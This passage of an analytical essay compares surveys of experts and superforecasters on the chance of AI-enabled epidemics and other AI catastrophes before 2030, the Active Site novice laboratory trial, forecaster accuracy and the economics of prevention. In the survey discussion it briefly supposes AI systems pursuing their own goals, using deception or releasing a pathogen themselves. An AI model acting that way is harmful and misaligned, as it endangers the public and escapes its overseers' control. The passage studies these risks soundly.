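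However, wealthy societies have more to spend on safety. In the pooled estimates, high-income countries had about half the excess death rate of middle-income ones, even though their populations were generally older. Wealth alone was not enough, as the high death toll in the United States showed. Rich countries also paid for much of the work behind the vaccines. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths across 185 countries in its first year. Many people in poorer countries got these vaccines late, but without rich buyers there might have been far fewer doses for anyone.

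This supports the claim that total wealth makes societies safer. It is little help in deciding whether a few people should own so much of it. Large fortunes can pay for prevention, as AI companies have promised to do through Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, but donors choose what to fund and when to stop.

The escape argument is most convincing for food-price crises, which the rich can expect to escape almost unharmed. It is least convincing for an AI system beyond human control, because a shelter would offer little safety and its owner would have as much reason as anyone to prevent the disaster. Owners of AI companies have a different incentive, because they could profit enormously by continuing to build more powerful systems.

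*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that Korinek has evaluated taxes on robots and computing power, public investment funds, and "windfall clauses", under which companies share exceptionally large profits. Governments could use such measures to pay for vaccines or food reserves without relying on the goodwill of AI's owners, who may not expect to need them. But a windfall clause would raise money only after the profits arrived, which may be too late to prepare for an attack before 2030.

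## What forecasters expect before 2030

How much governments should spend on preparing for an attack before 2030 depends partly on how likely one is. There are too few past cases to calculate the odds, so researchers have asked for estimates from experts in biology, security or AI and from "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting political and other events. Their typical estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic are below 2% a year. A large survey of AI risk experts produced much higher figures, partly because it covered many other kinds of disaster.

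### The 2025 survey of biological risk

Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Williams and colleagues report that the experts' median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, and that the superforecasters gave similar answers.

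The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about 13 possible AI capabilities. Most expected these to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute thinks AI probably also has a second of these capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus that causes disease. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to be closed and well protected against misuse, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase above 0.3%.

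The 0.4% figure depends on conditions that do not hold in late 2026. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and the new American screening rules cover only federally funded research.

### The 2026 survey on the Active Site trial

The institute then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks with or without AI. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices would do. The table gives the median predictions for the share who would complete all three tasks.

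| Who made the prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but the virologists clearly misjudged how hard the work is for beginners. They were more accurate about AI, which they expected to raise the success rate by about a third, close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for these tasks with their statistical model.

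The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

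The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

### Why both surveys can be right

These results seem to conflict. By the time of the later survey, AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5% a year, yet respondents still gave a median of 0.3%, and then 0.2%.

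The most likely explanation is that the experts in the earlier survey assumed an AI system able to match top virologists on the test could also guide a beginner through the work. The trial suggests that the mid-2025 models were much better at matching virologists on the test than at guiding beginners. An estimate of 1.5% could still be reasonable for an AI system that does both.

The two surveys produced similar estimates when researchers asked about practical skill. In the earlier survey, the median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. In the later one, it was 1.3% if half of the novices completed the three laboratory tasks. The tasks differ, but most respondents in the later survey thought success at one would correlate with success at the other.

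Another explanation is that people change their minds less than they say they will. A forecaster who said in January 2025 that a certain test score would raise the risk fivefold might have found reasons to dismiss the score once AI achieved it. The two surveys used different panels, so they can't show whether this happened. According to TIME, the institute planned to survey the original experts again to check whether their estimates had risen as they predicted.

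The 0.2% estimate also depends on how quickly AI gets better at giving practical help. Respondents expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rise to 25%, or 19 people, would be hard to attribute to chance. Active Site's follow-up trial could therefore show fairly soon whether the low estimate needs to change.

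### The survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues, based at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked experts from 37 countries about a much wider range of harm that might occur by about September 2030. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

On average, the forecasters gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI's "dangerous capabilities" if nobody added new safeguards. This category covers harm from AI systems with abilities such as hacking, deception or weapons development, whether through misuse, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals. The estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. For deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, the estimates were 21% without new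 safeguards and 12% with those efforts.

The table converts the yearly estimates of an epidemic into five-year totals, assuming that the risk stays constant.

| Source | What counts | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 1.5%, or 7.3% if AI matches top virologists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median after the trial | A human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 1.0% |
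| Saeri and colleagues, average expert | Harm from dangerous AI capabilities with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or comparable damage to society | 21.5%, or 12% with new safeguards |

The financial threshold probably explains much of the gap, since a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could count in the survey of AI experts but not in the surveys about epidemics. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. If an expert added up losses over five years, losses of $10 billion a year would reach half the new threshold.

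Experts also gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with new safeguards, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. It is hard to see how data centres could kill a million people by 2030, but easier to imagine them causing large costs or lasting damage to nature. Because the experts gave each risk a single probability covering every kind of harm, their estimates don't show how likely mass deaths are.

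Averages also tend to be higher than medians when a few people give very high answers. If nine experts said 1% and one said 50%, the median would be 1% but the average 5.9%. The institute's figures are medians, while those of Saeri and colleagues are averages.

The choice of experts may matter too. They rated only the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. By contrast, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team found little concern about an existential threat among the more than 4,000 AI researchers it surveyed. That is a different question, since AI could do $100 billion of damage without threatening humanity's survival.

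News reports can hide these differences. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a roughly 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". This description leaves out the fact that a purely financial loss could count.

Combining the survey's 24 risks into one total would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and one event could belong to several of them. If the 18 risks that experts rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding the risks up.

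### The missing forecast for hunger

None of these surveys includes a question about hunger caused by AI, and there appears to be no published estimate of its probability. The closest result is for "inequality and unemployment", which experts gave an 11% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 even with new safeguards. Much of that figure could reflect large financial losses, so it is not an estimate of hunger.

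Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated agriculture and manufacturing as less vulnerable to AI than most sectors, because these two sectors use less of it. This is only slightly reassuring, because a long power failure would also hurt farms that use no AI.

A forecast of AI-caused hunger would be hard to check, because hunger usually has several causes. Researchers could instead ask for the probability of events that are easier to verify, such as a cyberattack cutting power to at least 10 million people for a month before the end of 2030, or food aid falling by half again. Forecasters would then only have to judge how much hunger each event would cause.

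### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult tests. In the institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. This comparison favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, because it leaves out predicted advances that didn't happen. Still, the forecasters' large error on the virology test was in the same direction.

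Forecasters have also overestimated AI's practical help. The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely, but large enough to rule out most of the predictions. Even if the superforecasters' prediction of 16% had been correct, a result as low as four successes among 77 people would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

Forecasters may have made both errors because they mistakenly believed that answering questions about laboratory work is nearly as hard as doing it. If so, they would have expected AI to pass the tests late and to be very useful in a laboratory once it did. Faster progress on tests suggests more danger, but weaker practical help suggests less, so forecasters' surprise at AI's test scores is not enough reason to raise every estimate of risk.

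But if forecasters are still underestimating progress, their estimates for 2030 may be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey on AI disasters, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe would be about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

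Superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately, but experts did better at forecasting AI progress. Being right about the trial made only a modest difference to estimates of risk. The 15 people who predicted its results most accurately gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large outbreak in 2028, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results.

### How far to trust estimates of rare events

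If no large human-caused epidemic occurs before 2030, that will be only weak evidence about whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of five years without one is 98.5% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 92.7% if it is 1.5%.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that it is unclear whether this skill carries over to longer-term questions. In the 2022 tournament the post describes, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts tried to persuade one another. They disagreed even about which past biological attacks to count. Some wanted to count only successful attacks, while others also wanted to count failed or suspected ones.

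The differences were greatest for the most extreme outcomes. The median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, a hundred times the superforecasters' median of 0.01%. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and their answers were not entirely consistent. They gave disastrous epidemics a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

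These forecasts are still useful because the alternatives are worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but accepts that its forecasts may be wrong. A government that uses no estimate must still decide how much to spend, and that decision implies some view of the risk.

Estimates deserve more trust when the question is specific. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the researcher Tim van Erven criticized an earlier survey about AI and human extinction for not specifying how extinction would happen. The institute's questions about epidemics largely avoid this problem because they include a death toll, a year and a measurable AI capability.

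A single person's prediction deserves more caution than a survey, because individual error affects a large group's answers less. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic put the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). He warned of threats to human survival, infrastructure and livelihoods, which are very different outcomes. His figure is far above the typical answers in the surveys.

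Respondents' estimates of the risk in 2028 were much closer together after they saw the trial's results. This agreement doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make estimates converge whether or not they are right.

### Why a small risk can justify large spending

A government can compare the cost of a prevention programme with the average number of deaths it would prevent. A programme that halved the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.1%, would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year if such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. Righetti values a prevented death at roughly $8 million, so the programme would be worth about $800 million a year.

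The table repeats this calculation for a wider range of estimates. The lowest and highest risks are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers respondents gave before they saw the trial's results. The last column uses Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic.

| Yearly risk before the programme | Yearly value if 100,000 people would die | Yearly value if 2.5 million people would die |
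|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $20 million | $500 million |
| 0.2% | $800 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | $4 billion | $100 billion |

At the middle estimate, a programme costing several hundred million dollars a year could be worthwhile even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people. At the lowest estimate, it would be worthwhile only if the epidemic killed far more. Measures such as disease monitoring would also help against natural pandemics, so these figures understate their full value.

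Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that people would consider a 10% risk of catastrophe "intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation, GlobeNewswire reports. The comparison is inexact because his survey's definition of catastrophe includes purely financial losses, but a nuclear regulator would also worry about a far smaller risk of mass death.

The calculation does not show that every expensive safeguard is worth buying. A programme that cut the risk by 1% instead of half would be worth a fiftieth as much. The money could also save lives elsewhere. The World Food Programme expects to fall nearly $6 billion short of its needs in 2027, and the people it cannot help are already hungry. To choose between these uses, a government would need to know how many deaths an extra dollar would prevent in each. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which safeguards would work or what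 they would cost.
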